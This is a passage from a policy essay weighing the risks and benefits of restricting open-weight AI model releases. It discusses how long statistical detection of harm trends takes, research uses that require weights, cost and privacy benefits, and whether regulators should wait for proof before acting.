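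Common harms are much easier to study. If incidents fell from 200 a year to 100, about five weeks of data would be enough to detect the change. Detecting a fall from 200 to 180 would take roughly three years. These figures also depend on incidents being independent. One criminal group can attack dozens of companies in a week, so researchers should count campaigns instead of victims or allow for the clustering in some other way.

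For rare harms, researchers will have to rely mostly on evidence from earlier in the causal chain, such as the capability of the models people can download and success rates in controlled studies. Fraud and sexual images are common enough to measure directly, but a rule that reduces them may not reduce the risk of a rare attack on a power grid, which involves different people and skills.

### What a rule might cost

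The benefits of open weights should be measured in the same way as the risks. The benefit lost to a rule is how much more useful the blocked model would have been than the best available alternative.

The most careful evidence on research comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study looked at papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open models. It found 258 uses that required the weights, in 242 papers, and compared them with 137 papers that used closed models.

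They sorted the work into eight types. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings, mostly needed the weights. The only type that didn't need them was prompting, which means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs. Prompting was almost all that researchers did with closed models.

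This is good evidence that some research can't happen without weights. It doesn't show how much research would stop if a rule prevented new releases, because scientists could keep using models that were already released. Miller and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that 49 needed its weights. Old models are less useful for studying abilities that only new ones have. After a rule took effect, a researcher could track the age of the models used in papers that need weights. If that age rose faster than before, scientists would probably be using older models because they couldn't get the weights of newer ones.

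AISI's tests give a rough idea of how much money open models save. One long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far, so it is fairer to compare costs on tasks that both models can do. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both completed every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price. Attackers get the same discount, so lower costs count as both a benefit and a risk.

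Avoided training costs are easy to exaggerate. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 cloud prices. If 1,000 companies used the models, their combined saving on training would be far less than $6 billion, because hardly any of them would have trained their own.

NTIA argued that open weights take some control of the market away from a few large developers. A researcher could check whether closed developers cut their prices after a strong open release, and whether those cuts got smaller once a rule made such releases rarer. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models do much to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing, so those markets need a separate measure.

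A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to another company. It loses that privacy benefit if it uses the model through an outside hosting company. Download counts don't show where a model is run, but researchers could survey hospitals and banks about where they run their models and what they would use if the weights weren't available.

None of this produces a single number to compare with the risks. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework offers no way to trade off benefits against risks, and NTIA called it "extremely difficult" to quantify either.

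### Whether to wait for evidence

NTIA's main argument against early restrictions was that banning some releases in 2024 would have given researchers, regulators and companies fewer chances to learn about the benefits and harms of open models. Any mistakes in the ban would also have stayed hidden, because nobody could have observed the benefits of models that were never released.

The argument against requiring proof of harm before restricting release is that a government can lift a restriction but can't take back published weights, so the proof may come too late for a restriction to work. NTIA conceded much of this. It said that restrictions work best before an open model has a dangerous capability, but that the evidence to justify them might appear only after someone had built or released such a model.

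NTIA's argument is strongest for effects that can be observed only after a release, such as what criminals do with a model and which businesses develop around it. It is weaker for capabilities, because officials can test closed models months before open ones catch up, as NTIA recommended. Officials could also give approved researchers the weights before everyone else. That would preserve much of the research and keep the decision reversible, provided that nobody leaked the weights.

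Serious incidents are rare, which is a reason not to demand proof from either side. At two incidents a year, gathering statistical evidence takes about nine years, but the time available to act is only a few months. A developer also couldn't prove that a release would never contribute to a disaster. Whichever side must provide proof will usually lose, so requiring it mostly keeps the law as it is.

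People deciding under uncertainty have to use rough probabilities instead. Suppose that holding a model back for six months of testing would cost its users $300 million in lost benefits, and that a dangerous flaw, which the tests would catch, would cause $20 billion in damage. If the chance of such a flaw is 2%, the delay prevents an expected $400 million of damage and is worth it, but if the chance is 1%, the delay prevents only $200 million and is not worth it. None of the studies described here could be used to distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance, and reasonable people will disagree about which is closer.

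Preparation is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether a rule changed risks and benefits. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, a government that waits to design its tests until a closed model shows a dangerous skill will probably finish too late to use them.
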